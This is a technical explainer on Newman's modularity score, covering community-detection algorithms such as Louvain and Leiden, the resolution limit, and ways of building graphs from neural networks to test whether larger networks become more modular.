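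*Q* = Σ [*l*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²]

where *l* is the number of edges inside a module, *d* is the total degree of its nodes, and the sum runs over the modules. The two versions agree because, within one module, the *A*ᵢⱼ add up to 2*l* and the products *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ add up to *d*². The squared term also makes sense directly. A module has a share *d*/2*m* of all the loose ends, so the chance that both halves of a random edge belong to it is that share squared. Brandes, Delling and colleagues (2006), in *Maximizing Modularity is hard*, point out that the two terms pull in opposite directions. Large modules contain more edges, but splitting the graph into many small ones keeps the squares down.

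Q always lies between −1/2 and 1. It is −1/2, for example, when a graph has two layers, every edge runs from one layer to the other, and each layer is a module. No edges then fall inside a module, though half would by chance. Q is 0 if the modules contain exactly as many edges as expected by chance, and it can come close to 1 only if there are many modules with hardly any edges between them. Newman and Girvan usually found values between 0.3 and 0.7 for networks with strong groups.

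### An example with two triangles

An example graph has two triangles, one with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other with nodes 4, 5 and 6, joined by an edge between nodes 3 and 4. It has seven edges, so 2*m* is 14, and nodes 1 to 6 have degrees 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2.

The natural division makes each triangle a module. Each has three internal edges and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 5/28 to Q. Together they give a Q of 5/14, or about 0.357.

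The pair version gives the same answer. Within one triangle, the *A*ᵢⱼ add up to 6 and the chance terms to 49/14 = 3.5, which leaves 2.5. The two triangles together give 5, and dividing by 14 gives 5/14.

| Division | Share of edges inside modules | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 6/7 = 0.857 | (7² + 7²)/14² = 0.500 | 0.357 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 5/7 = 0.714 | (4² + 10²)/14² = 0.592 | 0.122 |
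| All six nodes together | 7/7 = 1 | 14²/14² = 1 | 0 |
| Every node alone | 0 | (4 × 2² + 2 × 3²)/14² = 0.173 | −0.173 |

Moving node 3 into the other triangle's module lowers Q for two reasons. Two edges now cross between modules instead of one, and the larger module would contain more edges by chance. None of the 203 possible divisions of the six nodes scores higher than the two triangles.

### Weights and directions

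*Analysis of weighted networks* (Newman, 2004) treats an edge of weight 3 as three parallel edges of weight 1. The formula stays the same, except that *A*ᵢⱼ becomes the weight of the edge between *i* and *j*, *k*ᵢ the weighted degree, and *m* the total weight in the graph. Fractional weights work too, because one can choose a smaller unit of weight.

If the edge between the triangles has a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the natural division scores 0.484. With a weight of 3, it scores 0.167. With a weight of 4, it scores 0.10, and dividing the nodes into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} scores higher, at 0.16. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the score, so a network does not score higher merely because all its weights are larger.

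Newman assumed that no weight is negative, but many weights in a neural network are. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023) describes a version of Q for graphs with negative weights. Q is calculated separately for the positive and negative edges, and the best division is the one with the largest difference between the two scores.

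Connections in most neural networks also have a direction, from input to output. For directed graphs, Leicht and Newman use

*Q* = (1/*m*) Σᵢⱼ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢⁱⁿ*k*ⱼᵒᵘᵗ/*m*)

where *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge runs from *j* to *i*, *k*ᵢⁱⁿ is the number of edges that arrive at *i*, and *k*ⱼᵒᵘᵗ is the number that leave *j*. An edge adds more to Q if it comes from a node that sends out few edges or goes to one that receives few, because such an edge is less likely to arise by chance. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) still gives this as the directed form.

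Leicht and Newman tested a directed version of Q on a network of 32 nodes in two groups of 16. They placed the edges at random, but made edges between the groups more likely to point from the first group to the second. The ordinary version of Q, which ignores direction, could not recover the groups, but the directed version put all but one of the nodes in the right group.

### Finding the best division

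*Modularity and partially observed graphs* (2021) defines the Q of a whole graph as the highest score that any division of its nodes achieves. Q is never negative, because putting all the nodes in one module scores 0. The search for the best division also determines the number of modules, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

A graph with six nodes has only 203 possible divisions, so we can check them all. The retina network has 23 nodes and about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ possible divisions, which would take a computer more than a year to check at a billion per second. More efficient exact methods can still handle graphs of that size, but not very large ones.

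Brandes and colleagues proved that maximizing Q is NP-hard, so no algorithm can find the maximum efficiently for every graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard: divide a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. For example, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 can be divided into two groups of 2, 2 and 3, each adding up to 7.

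Brandes and colleagues turn the list into a graph with a dense cluster for each group and an extra node for each number. Each extra node has as many edges to every cluster as its number, so a node for the number 3 has three edges to each. The best division puts each cluster in its own module and shares the extra nodes among the modules. Q is highest when the modules have equal total degrees, and it reaches a certain threshold only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for maximising Q would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

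DasGupta and Desai (2011), in *On the Complexity of Newman's Community Finding Approach*, showed that finding the best division is hard even when only two modules are allowed and every node has nine edges. According to *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018), it is NP-hard to guarantee a score within any fixed factor of the maximum. These results concern the worst cases, and practical searches often do well. But the Q that researchers report for a large network is almost always a lower bound on the maximum, because a better division may exist.

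#### Newman's spectral method

Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, begins by dividing the graph into two. Each node gets a number *s*ᵢ, which is +1 in one module and −1 in the other, so that

*Q* = (1/4*m*) Σᵢⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, with *B*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*

This sum covers all pairs of nodes, and the *B*ᵢⱼ form the modularity matrix. If the *s*ᵢ could be any numbers whose squares add up to the number of nodes, *Q* would be highest when they were proportional to the matrix's leading eigenvector. (Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only scales it by a constant, and the leading eigenvector has the largest constant.) Since the *s*ᵢ can only be +1 or −1, Newman calculates the leading eigenvector and keeps only the signs of its entries. Nodes with positive entries go into one module and the rest into the other.

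For the two triangles, the leading eigenvector is approximately (0.44, 0.44, 0.33, −0.33, −0.44, −0.44), and its signs separate the triangles. The entries for nodes 3 and 4 are smallest in magnitude because their ties to their own modules are weaker.

The method then tries to split each module again in the same way. It keeps using the degrees from the whole graph, because deleting the edges between modules would change the chance terms. It stops when no split it finds raises Q. In the example, even the best split of a triangle lowers Q by 0.163, so the search ends with two modules.

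Newman also added a fine-tuning step after each split. The program moves every node to the other module once, one at a time, always choosing the move that raises Q most or, if none raises it, lowers it least. It then returns to the division with the highest Q and repeats the process until Q stops rising. This typically increases Q by a few per cent.

Newman compared his spectral method with an older search called extremal optimisation. The two scored almost the same on graphs of up to about a thousand nodes, but on a network of 27,519 physicists the spectral method reached a Q-score of 0.723 and the older one 0.679. If a search gets worse as graphs grow, a comparison of small and large neural networks will understate how modular the large ones are.

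#### Louvain

The most popular search today is the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). It starts with every node in its own module. It then takes one node at a time, calculates how much Q would change if the node joined each of its neighbours' modules, and makes the best move if that raises Q. It repeats this for all the nodes until no single move raises Q.

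Each calculation is quick. Joining two modules changes Q by

*e*/*m* − *d*₁*d*₂/2*m*²

where *e* is the number of edges between them and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their total degrees. For a single node, *d* is just its own degree.

Suppose the program takes the nodes of the two triangles in order. Moving node 1 in with node 2 would raise Q by 0.102, but moving it in with node 3 would raise Q by only 0.082 because node 3 has a higher degree, so node 1 joins node 2. Node 3 then joins them both. Node 4 would lower Q by joining the first triangle, so it pairs up with node 5. But pairing node 5 with node 6 gives a higher Q, so node 5 moves there, leaving node 4 alone. On the second round, node 4 joins nodes 5 and 6, and the division is complete.

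In the next phase, the program shrinks each module to a single node. The two triangles become two nodes joined by one edge, and each node has a loop that represents its triangle's three edges, so Q stays the same. The program then repeats the first phase on the smaller graph. Joining the two nodes would lower Q by 0.357, so the search stops.

In 2008 the method divided a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. In a much-studied network of 34 karate club members, it found six modules in its first pass and four by the end. The club had actually split into two factions, so a division with a high Q need not match the one people care about.

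#### Leiden and the fault it repairs

*From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) showed that Louvain can produce modules whose parts are not connected to each other. Suppose a module consists of two clusters linked only by one node. If that node also has many edges elsewhere, Louvain may move it to another module, leaving the two clusters disconnected. Each remaining node may still have most of its edges inside its own cluster, so moving any one of them would lower Q, and Louvain leaves them in place. Once Louvain has merged the module into a single node, it can't separate the clusters.

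A division that puts two unconnected clusters in one module never has the highest possible Q. There are no edges between the clusters, so *e* is 0 in the formula for joining two modules, and joining them always lowers Q. This error also lowers the number of modules, because Louvain counts the two clusters as one.

Traag and colleagues tested Louvain on six large networks and found that up to 16 per cent of its modules were disconnected in this way. Up to 25 per cent were badly connected, meaning that a further search could split them and raise Q. Running Louvain again from its own result raised Q but left more modules disconnected.

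The Leiden algorithm adds a step between moving the nodes and shrinking the modules. Within each module, the program starts again from single nodes and merges them into smaller, well-connected groups. It picks each merge at random from those that raise the score, favoring larger gains. It then shrinks these groups, rather than whole modules, to single nodes. Groups from the same module start the next round together, but any of them can now leave.

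Leiden guarantees that every module is connected. If it is run repeatedly until the modules stop changing, it also guarantees that no set of nodes can be moved from one module to another to raise Q. It may still miss the maximum, since a better division might require several moves at once. On a network of 317,080 researchers linked by joint publications, the best Leiden result was a Q of 0.8387, compared with 0.8262 for Louvain.

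### Why repeated runs disagree

Most versions of Louvain visit the nodes in random order, and Leiden makes random choices too. Two runs on the same graph can therefore produce different divisions, often with almost the same Q.

*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) explains why this is so common. If a graph has *k* modules of equal total degree, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/*k*². For 20 modules, that is only 0.005, and there are 190 possible pairs. One can also merge several pairs at once, or larger sets. Even if the modules form a chain and only neighbours can merge, there are 2¹⁹ ways to combine them, or about half a million. Not all of these score close to the maximum, but so many do that a search can easily find a good division without finding the best one. The problem gets worse as the number of modules grows,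 so it especially affects tests of a hypothesis about large, modular networks.

Good and colleagues give the example of a ring of 24 groups, each with five fully connected nodes and a single edge to the next group. Treating every group as a module gives a Q of 0.8674. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises it to 0.8712 because of the resolution limit, Q's tendency to favour merging modules that are small relative to the graph. The scores differ by less than half a per cent, although the second division has half as many modules. Researchers can therefore measure Q quite precisely and still get the number of modules badly wrong.

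Divisions with nearly equal Q-scores can also group the nodes differently. Good and colleagues collected high-scoring divisions of a bacterium's chemical reaction network, which has 482 nodes, and found that almost half of the disagreement between divisions came from the two largest modules. Louvain's divisions were more alike than those from simulated annealing, a slower search that sometimes accepts a worse division to avoid getting stuck. The average density of the modules varied about half as much between Louvain runs as between simulated annealing runs. Repeating a single algorithm can therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

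A careful report should state the algorithm, the number of runs and the random seeds, which fix the algorithm's random choices so that others can repeat them. It should also give the best result, how much Q and the number of modules vary across runs, and how closely the divisions agree. Good and colleagues are particularly wary of algorithms that always return the same division, which hide this variation.

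The report should also state the resolution setting, usually written γ. Many programs multiply the chance term by γ, and only γ = 1 gives the standard Q. Higher values favour more, smaller modules. The two triangles remain the best division for any γ between about 0.29 and 2.33. Below that range the best division is a single module, and above it the best division splits the triangles. If a study used different values of γ for small and large networks, the number of modules could change for that reason alone.

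## How is a neural network turned into a graph that Q can score?

To score a neural network with Q, researchers first have to choose the nodes and edges of its graph. They usually use the weight graph, where the nodes are neurons and each edge records the size of the weight between two neurons. Other graphs connect neurons that are active at the same time, or that affect the output in similar ways. The same network can look modular on one of these graphs and not on another.

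### Graphs built from weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. The edge between neurons *i* and *j* in neighbouring layers has the weight

*A*ᵢⱼ = |*w*ᵢⱼ|

Taking the absolute value of each weight keeps every edge positive, as Newman's formula requires. It also makes a connection that suppresses a neuron count as much as one that excites it. The edges have no direction, and the graph leaves out the biases.

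Convolutional networks need a different kind of node. They slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image, and each layer produces a stack of filtered images, called channels. Filan and colleagues made each channel a node. A small grid of weights connects each channel to each channel in the next layer, and they added up the absolute values in that grid:

*A*ᵢⱼ = Σ |*K*ᵢⱼ(*u*, *v*)|

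where *u* and *v* are the row and column in the grid. For example, a grid that detects vertical edges might have three rows of 1, 0, −1. Its edge weight is 6, although the plain sum of its entries is 0. Using the square root of the sum of squares instead, which would give about 2.4 here, led to essentially similar results. Two neighbouring layers of 64 channels with three-by-three grids have 36,864 weights between them, but only 4,096 edges.

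Many convolutional networks also use batch normalisation, which divides each channel's output by its standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned number γ. Filan and colleagues multiplied the weights by γ/σ to account for this.

In language models, the nodes can be attention heads. Each head reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its result to the same list for later heads to read. Two matrices determine what a head writes, but as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, only their product affects the output. If *W* is that product and *R* is a matrix through which a later head reads, a natural edge weight is

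*A* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the first head writes in only one direction and the second reads in only one direction, *A* is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the second head reads exactly what the first writes, and 0 if the directions are perpendicular.

Researchers have drawn head graphs for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The residual stream of its smallest version has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.03. So even unrelated heads have weak edges between them, and these can add up when there are many heads.

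### Why weights can mislead

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, its activity becomes ten times larger, but the next layer receives the same signals. The network computes the same function even though its weight graph has changed.

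A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs shows how much this can matter. One path runs from *x*₁ through *h*₁ to *y*₁, another runs from *x*₂ through *h*₂ to *y*₂, and a weaker connection runs from *x*₁ to *h*₂.

| | Original network | After rescaling *h*₂ by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ to *h*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁ to *y*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ to *h*₂ | 1 | 10 |
| *x*₁ to *h*₂ | 0.5 | 5 |
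| *h*₂ to *y*₂ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Best division | {*x*₁, *h*₁, *y*₁} and {*x*₂, *h*₂, *y*₂} | {*h*₁, *y*₁} and {*x*₁, *x*₂, *h*₂, *y*₂} |
| Q | 0.389 | 0.102 |

If both inputs are 1, *y*₂ is 1.5 in either version, but Q has fallen by almost three quarters and *x*₁ has moved to the other module. Rescaling *h*₂ by 0.5 instead would raise Q to 0.442.

Training can limit how much a neuron's weights are rescaled. Many training methods penalise the sum of squared weights, and for a given function that penalty is lowest when each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large overall. Networks trained with different penalties could therefore differ in Q only because their weights are scaled differently. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the sending neuron's activity, and dividing it by that of the receiving neuron's, ensures that rescaling a neuron doesn't change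 the graph. The correction for batch normalisation only partly solves this problem, because γ can also be ten times larger if the next layer's weights are ten times smaller.

Strong connections can also cancel each other out. Suppose one input feeds two neurons with a weight of 5 each, and both neurons feed the same output, with weights of 3 and −3. If the neurons have equal biases and no other inputs, their effects on the output cancel. The weight graph then has two strong paths from the input to the output, even though the input has no influence on the output.

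Leaving out biases causes a similar error. A ReLU neuron with a single input between 0 and 1, a weight of 5 and a bias of −6 never activates, but its edges still count towards Q. The 2022 group considered this a serious warning sign that weight graphs might not capture how a network behaves.

A more basic difficulty is that neurons may be the wrong nodes. One neuron often carries several features, which are properties of the input that the network tracks. Suppose a network copies two numbers, *a* and *b*, using two hidden neurons that have no activation function and hold *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Half the sum of the hidden values is *a*, and half their difference is *b*. Each hidden neuron connects equally strongly to both inputs and both outputs, so the best division of the weight graph has a Q of 0. If the nodes were instead the sum and the difference of the hidden neurons, the graph would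 consist of two unconnected paths, with a Q of 0.5. Saha and colleagues' rotations revealed hidden modules in much the same way.

### Graphs built from activity and effects

Another approach ignores the wiring and connects neurons that behave alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared four measures of similarity between neurons in the same layer. In the table, *h*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, *x*ₚ is one number in the input, *y*ₒ is one of the outputs and L is the loss. The edge weight *S*ᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the formula's average over many inputs.

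| What makes two neurons alike | Quantity averaged over inputs |
|---|---|
| They are active on the same inputs (covariance) | (*h*ᵢ − mean of *h*ᵢ)(*h*ⱼ − mean of *h*ⱼ) |
| They are sensitive to the same changes in the input | Σₚ (∂*h*ᵢ/∂*x*ₚ)(∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*ₚ) |
| They change the outputs in the same way | Σₒ (∂*y*ₒ/∂*h*ᵢ)(∂*y*ₒ/∂*h*ⱼ) |
| Their effects on the loss depend on each other | ∂²L/∂*h*ᵢ∂*h*ⱼ |

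They used each measure both unchanged and divided by √(*S*ᵢᵢ*S*ⱼⱼ), for eight measures in all. The division turns covariance into correlation. It also solves the rescaling problem, because making one neuron ten times more active multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. Most had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, while others had two layers of 256 or five of 64. For each layer, they searched for the division of neurons with the highest Q, first using Newman's spectral method and then randomly moving single neurons.

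Lange and colleagues also varied how they trained the networks, including with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout raised Q greatly, and by more than penalties on large weights did, though the effect was much weaker in the wider networks. They had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each job over many neurons.

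Dropout hardly changed the number of modules. It seems to have raised Q by making the neurons within each module nearly identical, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. Lange and colleagues point out that this has little to do with the ordinary idea of a module. A group of identical neurons scores highly on a similarity graph even if it performs no separate function that an engineer would recognise.

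Layers of 64 neurons rarely had more than six modules, and training mostly made little difference to the number. This number depends on the modules' sizes as well as how many there are. It equals *e*ᴴ, where H = −Σ *r* ln *r* and *r* is the share of neurons in each module. Two modules of 32 neurons count as 2, but one of 60 and one of 4 count as only 1.26. Other studies simply count the modules, so their numbers may not be comparable.

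The eight measures also produced different groupings of neurons. Modules based on how neurons responded to inputs had little in common with modules based on how they affected outputs or the loss, including in the wider and deeper networks. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar modules. For the output-based measures, however, much of that similarity was already present in untrained networks, so it is weak evidence that training had produced real modules.

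The 2022 group had a similar problem in its early results, where a measure based on weight norms and one based on derivatives between nodes gave very different answers. A network might have statistically significant modularity by one measure but not by the other. A rise in Q with network size would therefore be much more convincing if it appeared on several kinds of graph.

### Measuring the information neurons exchange

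The group wanted to replace these measures with one based on how much information parts of a network send each other. The standard measure of shared information is mutual information:

I(B:C) = Σ P(*b*, *c*) log₂[P(*b*, *c*) / (P(*b*)P(*c*))]

where *b* and *c* are possible activities of two neurons, B and C, and P is how often they occur. If C simply copies whether B is active, and B is active for half of the inputs, they share 1 bit. If B is active for nine inputs in ten, they share only 0.469 bits, because B's activity is easier to predict.

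Two parts of a network can share information without exchanging any. The group gave the example of a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts would be correlated even if completely separate parts of the network produced them. A correlation graph can also link parts that don't exchange information.

Subtracting the information that both neurons share with the input doesn't help, because the input determines the activity of every neuron in an ordinary network, so nothing is left. For example, if neuron B divides the input by three and neuron C adds the result to the input, C depends on B, but B's output can be calculated from the input alone.

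To solve this, the group proposed intervening on B. The experimenter would set B to values it normally takes, chosen without regard to the current input, and see how C responds. In the formula, P(*c* | *b*) becomes P(*c* | do(*b*)), the probability of *c* when someone sets B to *b*. This would separate the duck counter from the shadow counter, since changing one would not affect the other.

To turn this into a modularity score, the group suggested calculating the information exchanged across every possible division into two modules, then dividing the average by the minimum. That would take far too much computing for a real network, although sampling divisions would reduce the amount needed. When the group published the idea, it had not proved the formula was right and had tried it only in a thought experiment with coin tosses.

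### The local interaction basis

The group had also begun to consider looking for modules among directions in a layer's activity instead of neurons. Bushnaq later worked on this at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses new axes for each layer, much as one can simplify the copying network by using a sum and a difference as its nodes.

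The method records a layer's activity on many inputs, drops the directions in which the activity hardly varies, and rescales the rest to vary equally. Then, working backwards from the last layer, it calculates how each direction affects the next layer, drops those with almost no effect, and rotates the axes to try to leave as few strong interactions as possible.

Each new direction becomes a node. For a single input, the influence of direction *j* on direction *i* in the next layer is

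*f*ⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂*F*ᵢ/∂*f*ⱼ) dα

where *f*ⱼ is the activity along direction *j* and *F*ᵢ is the function that calculates the activity along direction *i*. The integral averages the slope as α scales the whole layer's activity up from zero to its actual value. The strength of the interaction, *E*ᵢⱼ, is the root mean square of this influence over many inputs.

The edge weight is log(*E*ᵢⱼ/ε), where ε is the smallest interaction the network needs to remain accurate. The companion paper on degeneracy explains the logarithm. Some changes to a module's parameters don't affect the network's output, but each connection to another module restricts those changes. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated that this restriction grows roughly with the logarithm of the connection's strength. If ε is 0.01, two connections of strength 0.1 count as much as one of strength 1, although their strengths add up to only 0.2.

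Bushnaq and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm to find the division with the highest Q. They first tested the method on networks that add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. Networks typically solve this task by combining waves of several frequencies, and the researchers hoped to find a module for each frequency. This worked only sometimes. Their clearest example came from one of five networks, and they had to lower the resolution setting γ from 1 to 0.5 to get it.

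The method did better at finding sparse interactions in small image classifiers. With only 25 connections between each pair of layers, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction in each layer accounted for almost all of the networks' ability to distinguish animals from vehicles.

The method worked poorly on language models. Bushnaq and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 small, which has 85 million parameters by their count, and TinyStories-1M, which has 1 million. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions in the main layers before the loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a fairly large rise. The remaining interactions were still dense, and most of the directions they examined were hard to interpret. They found no evidence of modularity in either model.

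They suspect the method failed because it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A language model may store many more by letting them overlap, which works if only a few are active at once. No rotation could then give every feature its own axis. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against this method than against modularity in language models.

### Why Louvain has trouble with layers

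Even with suitable nodes and edges, the search for modules can go wrong because networks have layers. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, to train small networks to move around a grid towards a goal or a key. They penalised connections between distant neurons to encourage modules. The networks visibly separated into pathways for different directions of movement, but Louvain often split these pathways into pieces.

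Q's chance term assumes that any two nodes could be connected, but neurons in these networks connect only to neighbouring layers. A module that runs through several layers therefore contains many pairs of neurons that could never be connected, and the missing edges lower its score. Input neurons create a second problem because they often feed many neurons in the next layer. Louvain may treat such a dense patch as a module, although it covers only one layer of weights.

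The problem lies partly in Q itself. For example, a network might consist of two separate pathways, each a chain of 12 neurons with equal weights. Treating each pathway as a module gives a Q of 0.5. Splitting each pathway into two modules at its midpoint raises Q to 0.659, the highest possible score, so even a perfect search would report four modules instead of two.

Soligo and colleagues changed the search in several ways. They left out the input neurons at first, then assigned each one to the module with which it had the strongest connections. They also divided a second graph, whose edges were correlations between neurons' activities. Finally, they merged neighbouring modules of the weight graph as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One was isolation, the average over modules of

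*W*ᵢₙₜ / (*W*ᵢₙₜ + *W*ₑₓₜ)

where *W*ᵢₙₜ is the total weight inside a module and *W*ₑₓₜ is the total weight between it and the rest of the network. The other score measured how closely the division matched that of the correlation graph, beyond what chance would produce.

Compared with standard Louvain, merging alone raised isolation by an average of 16.8 per cent and the match with the correlation graph by 33.7 per cent. Initially leaving out the inputs raised isolation by a further 2.4 per cent but lowered the match by 1.6 per cent. The search was designed to increase these two scores, so the improvement is not surprising.

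Disabling the modules gives better evidence of what they do. In one network, overwriting a module's parameters with large negative values reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In another network, doing the same to a different module reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. So the modules had distinct jobs, at least in these small networks, which the researchers had trained to be modular. But the final divisions no longer maximise Q, so their module counts can't be compared directly with those from studies that use standard Louvain.

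## How do Q and the number of modules change with size when nothing modular has been learned?

The 2022 group proposed measuring Q and the number of modules in the best division for networks of different sizes. Both can change as a network grows, even if it has learned nothing. Extra depth raises both, extra width tends to lower Q slightly, and removing connections tends to raise Q. Only a rise beyond these effects would support the idea that larger networks learn to be more modular.

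### Why larger graphs divide into more modules

Suppose a graph has *m* edges and consists of *k* equal modules, joined in a ring by single edges. Since *k* of the edges run between modules, the share inside them is 1 − *k*/*m*. Each module has 1/*k* of the total degree, so the share expected inside by chance is *k* × (1/*k*)², or 1/*k*. This gives

*Q* = 1 − *k*/*m* − 1/*k*

With 100 edges, Q is 0.48 for two modules, 0.80 for ten and 0.48 again for fifty. For *m* edges, Q is highest when the number of modules, *k*, is about √*m*, where Q equals 1 − 2/√*m*. With 10,000 edges, Q peaks at 0.98 with 100 modules.

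Q and the number of modules can both increase with size even when a network has no real modules. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) shows this for a ring of nodes, each connected only to its two neighbours, so that every part of the ring looks the same. The best division of a 100-node ring has ten modules of ten consecutive nodes and a Q of 0.80, while the best division of a 10,000-node ring has 100 modules and a Q of 0.98.

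### The resolution limit

A graph can also have more real modules than the best division contains. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) gives the example of 30 cliques in a ring, with a single edge between neighbours. A clique is a group in which every node connects to every other. Each clique here has five nodes and ten edges, so the graph has 300 edges inside the cliques and 30 between them.

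If each clique is its own module, 300 of the 330 edges are inside modules and the share expected by chance is 1/30, so Q is 0.909 − 0.033 = 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs puts 15 more edges inside modules and raises the share expected by chance to 1/15, so Q is 0.955 − 0.067 = 0.888. The division with the highest Q therefore has 15 modules, although a person looking at a drawing of the graph would count 30.

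Merging two modules raises Q when more edges connect them than the *d*₁*d*₂/2*m* expected by chance, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their total degrees. Each clique has a total degree of 22, so the expected number is 22²/660, or 0.73, and one edge is enough to merge them. The expected number is even smaller in a larger graph, because 2*m* is larger. Good and colleagues calculated that, for five-node cliques, Q is highest when the cliques are merged in pairs once the ring has more than 22 of them, in threes once it has more than 66, and in fours once it has more than 132.

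| Cliques in the ring | Edges | Modules in the best division | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 20 | 0.859 |
| 60 | 660 | 30 | 0.921 |
| 120 | 1,320 | 40 | 0.945 |

The graph at the bottom has six times as many cliques as the one at the top, but only twice as many modules in its best division. Its Q is also higher, although its cliques are no better separated.

Fortunato and Barthélemy put the limit at about √(*m*/2) internal edges for two equal modules with one edge between them and one edge each to the rest of the graph. Smaller modules get merged. In a graph with a million edges, the limit is about 700 edges, so even two cliques of 38 nodes would count as one module. If the modules share more edges, the limit can be as high as a quarter of all the edges.

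This makes the number of modules hard to interpret. If Bushnaq's hypothesis is right, the true number would rise in proportion to the parameter count, but the measured number might rise only with the square root of that count. A plain ring with no modules also produces square-root growth, so a researcher who found such growth could not tell whether the network had modules.

The limit does not apply to some weighted graphs. Good and colleagues considered a graph in which each clique's connections to the rest have a total weight of 2, spread evenly over all the other cliques instead of only two neighbours as in the ring. With 30 cliques, the weight between any two is 2/29, or about 0.07, far below the 0.73 expected by chance, so merging them lowers Q. A fully connected neural network probably resembles this graph more than it resembles the ring, because it has weak connections almost everywhere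 between neighbouring layers. Heavy pruning removes the weakest weights and makes the network more like the ring. Pruning could therefore change the number of modules even if the weights it removed hardly mattered.

#### Changing the resolution

Reichardt and Bornholdt introduced the resolution parameter γ in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*. It multiplies the chance term, so two modules merge only if more than γ*d*₁*d*₂/2*m* edges connect them. In the ring of 30 cliques, any γ above 1.36 keeps neighbouring cliques in separate modules, but in a ring of 120, γ must be above 5.45.

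A researcher could raise γ in proportion to the number of edges, but this works only if the modules are all about the same size. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) describes a graph with two 13-node cliques and one large group of randomly connected nodes whose average degree is 100. Single edges join the three. A low γ merges the cliques, and a high γ splits the random group. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, no value of γ avoids both errors.

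The constant Potts model is a different score that subtracts a fixed amount for every pair of nodes in a module, whatever the size of the graph. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) cites a proof that this score has no resolution limit, under one formal definition of the limit. However, researchers must choose the fixed amount, and the results are not comparable with Q.

### Depth raises Q without any learning

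A neural network can have a high Q just because it has layers. The figures that follow come from applying Newman's formula to an idealised network, not from a published experiment. In this network, all layers have the same width, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and all weights are equal.

A network with four layers, counting the input and output, has three sets of weights. If the first two layers form one module and the last two form another, two of the three sets fall inside modules. Half the weight would fall there by chance, so Q is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, or about 0.167. The width cancels out, so Q is the same whether each layer has ten neurons or ten thousand.

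Sixteen layers have 15 sets of weights. In four groups of four consecutive layers, 12 of the sets fall inside modules. The first and last layers have connections on only one side, so the groups at the ends have slightly lower total degrees. If each set of weights counts as one unit, the four groups have total degrees of 7, 8, 8 and 7, which add up to 30. Then

*Q* = 12/15 − (7² + 8² + 8² + 7²)/30² ≈ 0.549

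| Layers of neurons | Modules | Share of weight inside modules | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.251 | 0.549 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.889 | 0.125 | 0.764 |

These are lower bounds, because a division can also split a layer between two modules. With sixteen layers, moving a quarter of a layer into each end group raises Q to 0.550. Here the number of modules is close to the square root of the number of sets of weights, so it rises with depth but not with width.

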